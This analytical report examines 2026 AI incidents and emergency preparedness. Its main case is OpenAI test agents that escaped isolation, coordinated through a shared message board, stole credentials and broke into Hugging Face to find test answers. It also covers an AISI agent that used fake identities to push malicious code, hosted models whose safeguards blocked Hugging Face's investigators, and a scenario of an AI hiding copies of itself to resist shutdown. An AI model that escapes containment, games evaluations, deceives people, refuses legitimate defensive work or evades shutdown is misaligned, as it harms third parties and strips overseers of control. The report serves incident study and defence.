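OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and got into outside systems, including Hugging Face's, apparently to look for the test's answers. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability.

The harm was limited. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that the agents opened no customer content except five datasets, all apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and software it distributes. But Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intrusion extended beyond those datasets. The agents also read an internal database, took credentials and gained permission to change source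 code.

#### What people had foreseen

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as matching a scenario the industry had been forecasting. Developers had also known for years about reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had documented models cheating in evaluations.

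The hacking test's creators had also given a more specific warning, that some of its tasks might be impossible. When OpenAI checked this afterwards for its technical report on the incident, it found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another while looking for other ways to get the answers.

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) calls the incident a familiar operational failure. Engineers have worked on isolated environments for more than 30 years and now assume that something will eventually break out, so they add more barriers and monitoring. OpenAI had isolated its agents from one another, but they could all reach a shared service connected to the outside. Horatau is largely right about the barriers, because people had recommended the missing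 precaution in writing long before 2026. That makes this part of the incident a predictable surprise.

The agents' cooperation was harder to foresee. Though working on separate tasks, they turned the shared service into a message board, which made one agent's discoveries available to the others. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part directly in the attack. Some people at OpenAI had already seen signs of this before July. The first messages date from May, and late that month an internal team noticed an agent using the board and other agents reaching the internet without permission.

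#### Three alerts at OpenAI

On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders got the diagnosis largely right, tracing the activity to agents in the hacking test, which were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI's report gives no reason for this advice. The staff may have seen hacking as normal in a test of hacking, which would fit Howitt's account of emergent crises. But they had noticed the unusual part and judged it tolerable, so better detection alone would not have changed the outcome.

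The second alert came on 5 July, after heavy activity by the agents had put the shared service out of action. This time responders found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline the same day, revoked credentials, rebuilt the service, blocked the weakness and reported it to the software's developer on 6 July. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service.

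By the standards of ordinary computer security, that was a fast and competent repair. It failed because it closed only the routes the agents had already used, while capable agents stayed connected to the same service and could look for others. OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of the message board or see what it meant, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. As a result, the people with the authority to order a broader response lacked the information they needed to do so.

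The monitoring tool raised a third alert, about an attack on OpenAI's own systems, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took control of more of the company's infrastructure. The next day OpenAI blocked the test completely, removed the shared service from that part of its research network and, at first, denied the agents' environments all outgoing network access. These measures did not require OpenAI to know which weakness an agent would find next. They also slowed its research, which may be why OpenAI had not imposed them earlier.

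Shutting down the models took longer than stopping the test. By 23 July staff had reported that everything using the experimental model family mainly responsible for the incident was off, but on 29 July they found another version still running. Even the developer could not fully suspend the model until it knew where all the versions were.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is a false alarm. This rule would probably have stopped the 27 June test, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI expanded that system after learning what to look for, and an alert a day ahead would have been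 less useful than the one its staff received two weeks ahead.

#### Detection and containment at Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and it noticed the intrusion when several alerts fitted together. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, more than two days after they got in. OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that Hugging Face had stopped the activity and begun containment before the two companies connected their investigations.

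Responders could have connected the signals sooner. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology firm noze, reports that several monitoring systems detected the activity but nothing raised the alerts to the right severity. Rob T. Lee, writing for the training organisation SANS, adds that each early probe was too minor to trigger escalation. Agents that try thousands of things at once produce thousands of failures, and Hugging Face, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, found the successful path hidden among them.

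Two days would be respectable against a human intruder but was slow against these agents, which OpenAI calculates went from running commands on a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, 44% took place on 11 July, a Saturday. OpenAI's three alerts also came at weekends. Neither company has blamed thin staffing, but Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, "any day of the week".

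Once Hugging Face knew about the intrusion, it relied mostly on standard measures. It closed the weaknesses, revoked and replaced credentials, and rebuilt affected machines. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), an industry review, lists mass replacement of credentials and rebuilding from clean copies among the measures that worked. Both would also have been useful against a human data thief, so Hugging Face could have them ready without planning for an AI attacker.

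Rebuilding was especially useful because the evidence was confusing. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, says the agents had scattered test code that responders could not distinguish from real hidden malware. The team rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure, so it did not have to sort one from the other. Reactor operators do the same when they restore cooling before looking for the leak.

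Containment still came too late to stop the agents from getting the private test material they were looking for, which they had downloaded on 12 July. But it ended an intrusion that was still spreading, and existing controls had already limited the damage. Dubach reports that these controls blocked 84 attempts to reach stores of credentials and keys, though the agents did get one file containing 136 keys. Hugging Face shut the agents out but could do nothing about the source, and the tests at OpenAI ran for six more days.

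#### When hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The staff first tried leading models that run on their developers' servers. To investigate the attack, they had to submit the attacker's commands and malicious code, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The noze summary names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

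The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Hugging Face ran it on its own hardware, so the logs and the passwords in them never left the company. Hugging Face says that AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually have taken days. The fuller analysis also recovered four times as many stolen secrets as a simple search of the logs had, so the company knew of more credentials it had to replace.

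Hugging Face said it had not anticipated the refusals. It found a substitute under pressure, much as New York's emergency managers did when they moved into a ship terminal. It was unusually well placed to do so because its business is hosting models like GLM-5.2, and it had the hardware and specialists to run one. A hospital with the same problem would probably have had to read the logs more slowly or pay someone else to read them.

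Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Lee agrees, and argues that a procedure for requesting exceptions from a provider is no substitute. Developers could also approve defenders in advance. OpenAI has a programme for this, but admitted Hugging Face only after the intrusion. Advance approval would give defenders the strongest models while leaving the safeguards on for everyone else. It would not help an organisation that had never applied, and the provider would still receive the sensitive data.

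Hugging Face does not want developers to remove the safeguards. But its solution requires good open-weight models, and their availability is partly a political question. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models.

#### Finding out whose agents they were

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but that it did not know which model was involved and was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. It also reported the incident to the police and advised users to replace their access tokens.

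OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company realised that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 20 July, while investigating the attack on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face again so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the intruder had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI announced the connection publicly on 21 July.

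Each company had part of the answer. If they had compared technical records on 17 July, they might have made the link three days earlier and perhaps prevented the events of 19 July. That depends on whether Hugging Face had found the server's name by then, which is not public. OpenAI began to look only because the agents had set off an alarm in its own network, and without that alarm the link might have taken much longer to find.

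Publishing early, without identifying the culprit, seems to have been the right decision. It let users protect themselves and ensured that OpenAI already knew of an unexplained attack when it found the credentials. But it also left several days for speculation about who was responsible. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had been Chinese. Before 20 July, officials inclined to suspect a foreign government would have had little public evidence against the idea.

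#### How long the intrusion lasted

Published accounts give its length as a weekend, four days, four and a half days or six days. Most of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each figure counts:

| What the figure counts | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' activity inside Hugging Face | 11–13 July | About 2.5 days |
| All the activity that Hugging Face recovered, including preparations on other systems | 9–13 July | About 4.5 days |
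| Time since the agents got back onto the internet | 8–13 July | Six calendar days |

Hugging Face's first disclosure mentioned a weekend, which roughly matches the top row. The company's detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026), covers the longer campaign, and Dubach reports that Hugging Face later corrected its wording to distinguish the weekend from the full campaign. The Cloud Security Alliance's "four day" breach is the same campaign, with its length rounded down. The Washington Examiner's count of six days probably starts on 8 July.

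The shortest figure is the fairest measure of Hugging Face's response, because the company could not have detected agents on other people's systems. A longer figure is fairer for OpenAI, because its agents first got around the network restrictions on 26 May, eight weeks before OpenAI connected them to the intrusion.

#### What outsiders could check

On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, five weeks after admitting responsibility. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt released *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days' work on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety organisation Redwood Research.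 They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they point out.

They studied how the agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July, a period that excludes the warnings in May and the alert of 19 July. They did not set out to judge the staff's decisions. The explanation for the slow response therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. It is easier to believe because it is unflattering to the company, which accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But nobody outside OpenAI has published an examination of why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

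The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the access METR thinks independent investigators need, including the ability to run the models, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Prosecutors may get some of this access before they do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve documents.

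### Similar incidents at other organisations

Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. In early August the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident of its own. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

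The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not escape. In the most serious case, an agent created false identities and pressed a volunteer who maintained a real software project to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but it had not expected behaviour this severe.

Two ordinary protections worked, and neither required anyone to predict what the agent would do. General network monitoring detected unusual traffic, although the institute had no system designed to watch this test as it ran, and a volunteer reviewed a stranger's code and rejected it. It would be unwise to rely on that kind of review, because a busier or more trusting volunteer might have accepted the code.

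By August, several organisations had had the same kind of incident within a few months while testing agents for dangerous abilities, so the next one to run such a test has little excuse for being surprised by it. The incidents cannot show how often agents misbehave in normal use, because they happened during these tests, usually with safeguards reduced, and some of the institute's prompts were misconfigured.

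### The autumn rise in AI-assisted attacks

People directed the AI-assisted attacks that increased in the autumn, mostly using old methods. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial models. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

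Japan's experience sounds less reassuring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from under 7 to about 52. Attacks may have risen by more or less than this, because organisations report breaches some time after they happen and one breach at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to report. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total does not show how many.

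The British and Japanese accounts can both be right. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month on a group of companies whose defences stop 99% of them, so ten succeed. If AI makes attacks so cheap that attackers make 8,000 attempts a month, the same defences let 80 through. The companies would have to stop 99.875% to keep the number at ten. Good practice can therefore prevent nearly every attack while the people who handle the rest have eight times as much work.

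The other explanation is that many organisations do not follow the usual security advice, which is to install updates promptly, ask for a second proof of identity at login, keep backups where an intruder cannot reach them and give each account only the access it needs. Nearly all of this works whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. Organisations that had put it off were unprepared for the autumn attacks, even though such attacks were foreseeable.

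Good practice has limits against more capable attackers. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software weaknesses, so Hugging Face had no update to install. But noze's summary argues that the agents turned a foothold into a serious breach mainly through three ordinary mistakes in how the company had set up access. Hugging Face could have corrected those mistakes in advance.

In Howitt and Leonard's terms, the autumn attacks were novel mainly in their scale. A regulator could handle one breach as routine, but when 52 arrive in a day, the same investigators have to decide which ones to leave. The Japanese figures measure the load on responders, not how well they managed it. The rise continued into December. On the 5th, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning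 over AI cyberattacks...* (2026).

Cheap open models helped the attackers, but an open model had also helped Hugging Face investigate. A government that restricted such models to hinder attackers would also take them away from defenders, who would be more likely to obey.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them. No such computer exists yet, so governments have had time to prepare. NIST began looking for replacement cryptography in 2016 and published the first three "post-quantum" standards in August 2024. These rely on problems that a quantum computer is not expected to solve.

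On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards.

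Preparation for quantum computers therefore turned out to be useful against AI. The post-quantum encryption standards replace the vulnerable mathematics, and a bank with weak encryption needs that replacement regardless of what weakened it. After Fukushima, American nuclear plants had similarly reused the preparations they had made for an airliner crash.

It also allowed officials to give useful advice while keeping the details secret. The companies told the US government before they told the public. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the new standards, as The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). A network manager can follow that advice without knowing which algorithm is weak. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery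 was valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but it too saw no immediate threat.

Secrecy prevents organisations with hundreds of systems from knowing which to replace first, and it can also cause alarm. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, but the price of Bitcoin fell sharply.

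The preparation was also unfinished. The standards were more than two years old, yet even Anthropic and OpenAI had not finished switching to them, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. New encryption also cannot protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded under the old kind. How well this response works will depend on how many organisations switch before someone else finds the weaknesses, which nobody could know in early December.

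#### HAWK

An earlier discovery is a reason not to assume that post-quantum cryptography in general is safe from AI. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026), Anthropic describes how its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing.

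Halving the strength is worse than it sounds. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the work an attacker has to do. Cutting a strength of 128 bits to 64 reduces the work by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{128}}{2^{64}} = 2^{64} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{19}$$

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). This was the easiest response of the year because nobody was using HAWK yet. The review process is meant to find such flaws before a standard reaches millions of devices, and here it did, with an AI model as one of the reviewers.

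Experts have studied the approved standards for longer than they studied HAWK, and the attack on HAWK does not show that the standards are weak. But experts examined HAWK for two years and missed a flaw that a model found in 60 hours, so their failure to find a flaw in another algorithm is now weaker evidence that it is safe. The sensible precaution is to have a second algorithm that would remain secure if the first were broken. NIST had begun to do this in March 2025, when it chose the encryption method HQC as a backup because it uses different mathematics from the main standard. Organisations can switch to such a backup quickly only if they build their systems so that they can change the algorithm without replacing everything around it.

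## Do lessons from pandemics, storms and reactors apply to AI incidents?

The AI incidents of 2026 were mild compared with a pandemic or a hurricane, so most of the evidence on how institutions cope with a severe surprise still comes from other fields. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues made an early case that the US government should prepare for AI emergencies the way officials prepare for terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics, without knowing exactly what form the threat will take or when it will come. They divided the work into detecting a threat, escalating it (getting the warning to someone senior enough to act) and responding. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 already names AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

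AI incidents differ from other emergencies mostly in degree. The differences are generally a reason to rely less on detailed plans for specific scenarios and more on capabilities suited to each kind of incident and on general capacity to respond. Lessons from other emergencies are least useful for an AI system that people can no longer stop.

### Speed

Forecasters can usually see a hurricane coming days ahead, but AI agents could do serious damage before anyone has read the first alert. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions.

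Engineers dealt with part of this problem long ago by automating the first response. Reactors shut down when a reading leaves the safe range, and American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the market falls 7% in a day. For AI accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends similar "circuit breakers" that operators install beforehand and can quickly reset. These handle only the fast part of an emergency, as at Three Mile Island, where the reactor shut down automatically but part of its core still melted.

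False alarms limit how much anyone can automate. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and its circuit breaker wrongly stops one in 10,000. Those ten stops a day are tolerable if each session just waits for a person to check it. But if every false alarm shut down a data centre, the company would soon disconnect the circuit breaker. Gruetzemacher therefore generally leaves the most drastic measures, such as cutting off power across a region, to people with the highest political authority.

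In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) suggests a gentler measure, which is to cap the number of orders an agent may place in an hour. The cap slows the agent whether it has made a mistake or an attacker has taken it over. Capabilities like these, which work against a whole kind of incident whatever the circumstances, are more useful when incidents move fast, because there may be no time to find the right plan.

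### An unknown culprit

A power cut caused by an AI system might look just like one caused by a thunderstorm, but Jackson points out that the repairs would be very different. Crews remove trees from the lines after a storm, whereas after an AI failure someone has to find the system that is destabilising the grid, shut it down and clear false information out of the power company's software. Working out what to shut down could take too long to help in the emergency.

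The culprit matters even more for diplomacy. In 2025 Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, reported on four exercises at RAND in which 50 current and former officials and analysts advised an imaginary US president. A cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The participants wanted very different responses depending on the answer:

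- **China.** Treat the attack as an act of war and move to deter Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan.
- **Terrorists.** Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- **An AI agent outside anyone's control.** Cooperate with China immediately to lock down networks.

A president could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. The participants did find measures they would take in any case, including strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They called these "no-regret" options, but the second doesn't fully fit that description, since isolating a data centre could leave a hospital without its records. Jackson recommends that operators build ways to cut off one customer's system without disconnecting the rest.

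Containment can therefore often begin before anyone knows the cause, as it did at Hugging Face and as it does in a reactor control room. This favours building capabilities that work for a whole kind of incident. Diplomacy is an exception. It favours a specific plan for each likely culprit, because there are only a few of them and the right response to one could be disastrous for another.

Some harms may be too gradual for anyone to recognise as an incident. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, observe that AI often causes harm far less directly and predictably than smoking does, and even with smoking it took decades to act on the evidence. Their example is institutions that gradually hand over important decisions to AI because it seems better on average, until nobody can oversee those decisions. A circuit breaker would have no distinct event to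 detect, but shared incident reports might help, because several organisations together could notice a pattern that none could see alone.

### Adversaries who can read the plan

A human attacker may well choose a target that a city's published evacuation plan leaves out, whereas a hurricane's course does not depend on the plan. An AI system might also choose targets this way, and the public text that developers train it on can include emergency plans.

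In the earlier invented example, a plan cut losses by 80% in one of 20 scenarios, while general capacity cut them by 15% in all 20. If an attacker knows which scenario the plan covers and picks another, the plan cuts losses by only $80\% \times t$, where $t$ is the share of its benefit that transfers to other scenarios. It then beats general capacity only if $t$ is above about 19%, compared with just over 14% when the scenario is random.

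This favours general capacity and measures that still work when the attacker knows about them. Replacing every password is one such measure, because the old passwords stop working even if the attacker expects the change. Governments can also publish who has the authority to act while keeping the triggers secret, but responders cannot practise with triggers they have never seen.

Gruetzemacher bases the choice of response on whether an adversary is involved. An accident usually stops when operators break the connection that drives it, so automatic measures suit accidents. An adversary may keep trying, so officials should escalate deliberately and keep each restriction in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

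| What the incident requires | Measures for an accident | Measures for an adversarial AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Action within a single data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, human approval at checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| Restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks | Network shutdowns, cutting off computing power, a coordinated international response |
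| Widespread shutdown of infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Cutting off power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

Responders may not know at first which column applies. OpenAI's agents behaved like an adversary, finding new routes whenever staff closed the old ones, although no one has established that they were trying to escape human control for its own sake. If engineers had reset a circuit breaker after a quick repair, the agents would have got out again.

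### Private control of systems and evidence

Public health laboratories can examine a virus themselves, whereas a government dealing with an AI incident usually needs the developer's logs and staff, and access to the model. Private companies also run most American reactors, but the nuclear regulator keeps its own inspectors at the plants. Wasil and colleagues proposed something similar for AI companies. They also suggested regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the three to five leading developers, because employees are often the first to notice a dangerous capability.

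Outsiders need to know whom to call as well as what to ask. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, compares three earlier crises to see what made coordination possible.

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. Private companies led the initial response together with the new National Cyber Security Centre, sharing information through informal contacts. That evening an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a domain name. Experts who knew one another could act without waiting for diplomats, or even for anyone to identify the attackers. But these contacts didn't reach everyone. According to Chatham House, some hospital trusts shut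 down their own systems because central advice had not come early enough.

Chatham House concludes that crises strengthen existing institutions and rarely create new ones that work. When the 2007–08 financial crisis hit all the major economies at once, central banks and finance ministries already had wide powers, and officials understood how the crisis was spreading. COVID-19 was at least as urgent, but governments argued about where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and left the WHO without the power to enforce anything.

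Three cases are too few to establish that conclusion, and the paper mainly examines whether a crisis leads to lasting rules, not whether the response limits the harm. WannaCry led to few international rules, although experts stopped it quickly. The conclusion still fits the Pentagon response in 2001, when the agencies already knew one another, and the July incident, when OpenAI and Hugging Face were slow to compare what they knew.

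Private control is therefore a reason to build general capacity, especially working contacts and the legal power to demand information. But the company that knows most about an AI incident may also be responsible for it, so officials need some way to check what it tells them.

### Responders who depend on AI

Emergencies often disable the equipment that responders need, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. AI could make this worse if emergency services come to rely on it to route calls or assign ambulances. In one of the RAND exercises, participants realised that an uncontrolled AI agent would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they planned to use against it.

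Many organisations also buy AI from the same few suppliers. A faulty model could fail everywhere at once, like River Bend's generators, and a backup based on the same model would fail too. Even a working model may be no use to responders if its safeguards block them, as Hugging Face found when it had to switch tools.

Jackson recommends keeping other means of communication and the ability to run infrastructure manually. This general capacity is expensive, because companies adopt AI partly to avoid paying for manual work, and staff who never practise the manual method will forget it. But it is also useful in other emergencies, such as a flood in which a dispatcher has to work with a radio and a paper map.

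### Few past events

AI disasters have almost no history, and a short record without one is weak evidence of safety. If no disaster has happened in $n$ years, the highest annual probability that would still leave a 5% chance of such a quiet period is:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After 100 years without a given kind of incident, the 95% upper confidence limit on its annual probability is about 3%. After four years, roughly the time since ChatGPT came out, the limit is about 53%. The true risk may be tiny, but the record alone cannot show that. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant from year to year, which is implausible when the models keep changing.

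Severe pandemics and reactor accidents are rare too, so planners in those fields also rely on near misses and analysis of how systems could fail. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies one such method to AI. Engineers map who or what controls each part of a system, then ask how each control could fail and cause a loss. Developers could share the resulting scenarios with governments for use in response plans and exercises, but they may be reluctant to because the scenarios would describe the developers' own weaknesses.

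Another option is to specify a response without forecasting when it will be needed or how likely that is. Mengesha and colleagues describe "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises particular safeguards if a model reaches a defined level of dangerous capability. These commitments require a reliable test of whether the model has reached that threshold. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers set different thresholds and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

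CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that a government unable to rank the scenarios make policymakers more aware of the risks and able to respond quickly. A lack of past events is a reason to build this general capacity. It is a weaker reason to forgo specific plans for handling cyberattacks, which are common enough that security teams know which methods recur.

### Suspending a model and recalling one

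AI incidents can also be easier to handle than other emergencies. If a company hosts a model on its own servers, it can suspend the model or return every user to an earlier version, perhaps within hours. Governments had to wait almost a year for a COVID-19 vaccine and then persuade people to take it. Investigators can run the same model again in a copy of the original environment to study what it did, which is impossible with an earthquake.

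Suspending a model works only if the company can find every running copy, which OpenAI at first failed to do in July. Rolling back a model also doesn't restore deleted files or make stolen data secret again. Even so, the power to suspend is a strong capability that a company can prepare without knowing the circumstances of an incident, and it has no real equivalent in a pandemic.

A developer gives up control of a model by releasing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Users can then often remove its safeguards. Wasil and colleagues write that weights cannot be "unreleased", so they focus mostly on prevention when they discuss stolen or published weights. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends stronger security for weights.

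Prevention may only buy time, because the cost of matching a given model keeps falling. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people can build or obtain a capable model, restricting models becomes less practical. Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend adaptation, by which they mean reducing the harm from a capability that is already widespread. They distinguish three ways to intervene, which they illustrate with a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails:

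1. **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. A company can keep its staff's contact details private.
2. **Defence** stops the use from causing the initial harm. The company can train staff to recognise the emails and let very few people open sensitive files.
3. **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards. The company can plant false documents among the real ones, so that a thief cannot rely on what was stolen.

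None of these requires the company to know which model the criminal used. The case for preparing to respond to a general kind of incident is therefore stronger with hosted models, while with released weights the case is stronger for prevention, followed by broader defences. Those defences are most worth building after a capability first appears in a hosted model and before it reaches models that anyone can download.

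### Where the analogy fails

The best argument against applying lessons from other emergencies is that a sufficiently capable AI system could resist the response. People have survived storms, pandemics and reactor accidents partly because none of these hazards was trying to defeat them, so responders could make mistakes, learn and try again. A sufficiently capable AI system could combine all the difficulties above by acting faster than officials, anticipating their plans and disrupting their communications. Gruetzemacher describes how it might also hide copies of itself on consumer devices, along with a small program that would monitor the news and restart it once governments had relaxed their restrictions. In what he calls "impossible" cases, people cannot regain control, and a response plan is useless. After an incident of this sort, people might never get the chance South Korea had after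 MERS to use what they had learned.

Jackson replies that most AI incidents will fall well short of this. He expects frequent accidents that cost money and disrupt services, and he thinks much of what emergency managers already have will still be relevant to them. Most measures that make a society resilient also work when nobody knows whether a person, a foreign state or an AI agent is to blame. The incidents of 2026 support his view, since responders did best with ordinary security measures.

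That is convincing for ordinary incidents, but it does not answer the argument about extreme ones, which Jackson deliberately sets aside. Gruetzemacher's answer is better: planners who identify an "impossible" case in advance may be able to turn it into a very costly one. For example, they could fit power stations with physical shutdown controls that no software can override. Reserves of food and medicine would also help, because leaders will be more willing to shut down a network if they know people can live without it for a while. Other fields already take precautions like these, but governments would have to take them before the incident began.

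Nobody knows how many of the extreme cases planners could convert in this way, or whether they would think of the right ones. A partial effort may also achieve less than it would in a pandemic, if Mengesha and colleagues are right that some loss-of-control scenarios require nearly every capability at once. Britain could improvise in 2020 when its plan did not fit, but a government that had lost control of a capable AI system might not have time to do so.

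## What is in place for AI incidents today?

An institution facing an AI incident needs information about what is happening, a plan for responding, the authority to act and the means to carry out its decisions. So far, governments have done the most about information. The EU and California already require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. American agencies have written voluntary guidance for companies on how to respond, and China has added AI to its national emergency plan. Proposed US powers to order an emergency shutdown are not yet law. The practical means of stopping a model belong almost entirely to the company that runs it.

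### What developers have to report

Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system causes death or serious harm to someone's health, seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, breaches legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or does serious harm to property or the environment. Since August 2025, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have had to report such incidents without undue delay. The EU's Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for these reports. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code or in some other way.

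California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* compares these rules with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

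| Rule | What the developer reports | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | August 2025, for the underlying duty |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | August 2025, for the underlying duty |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
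| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

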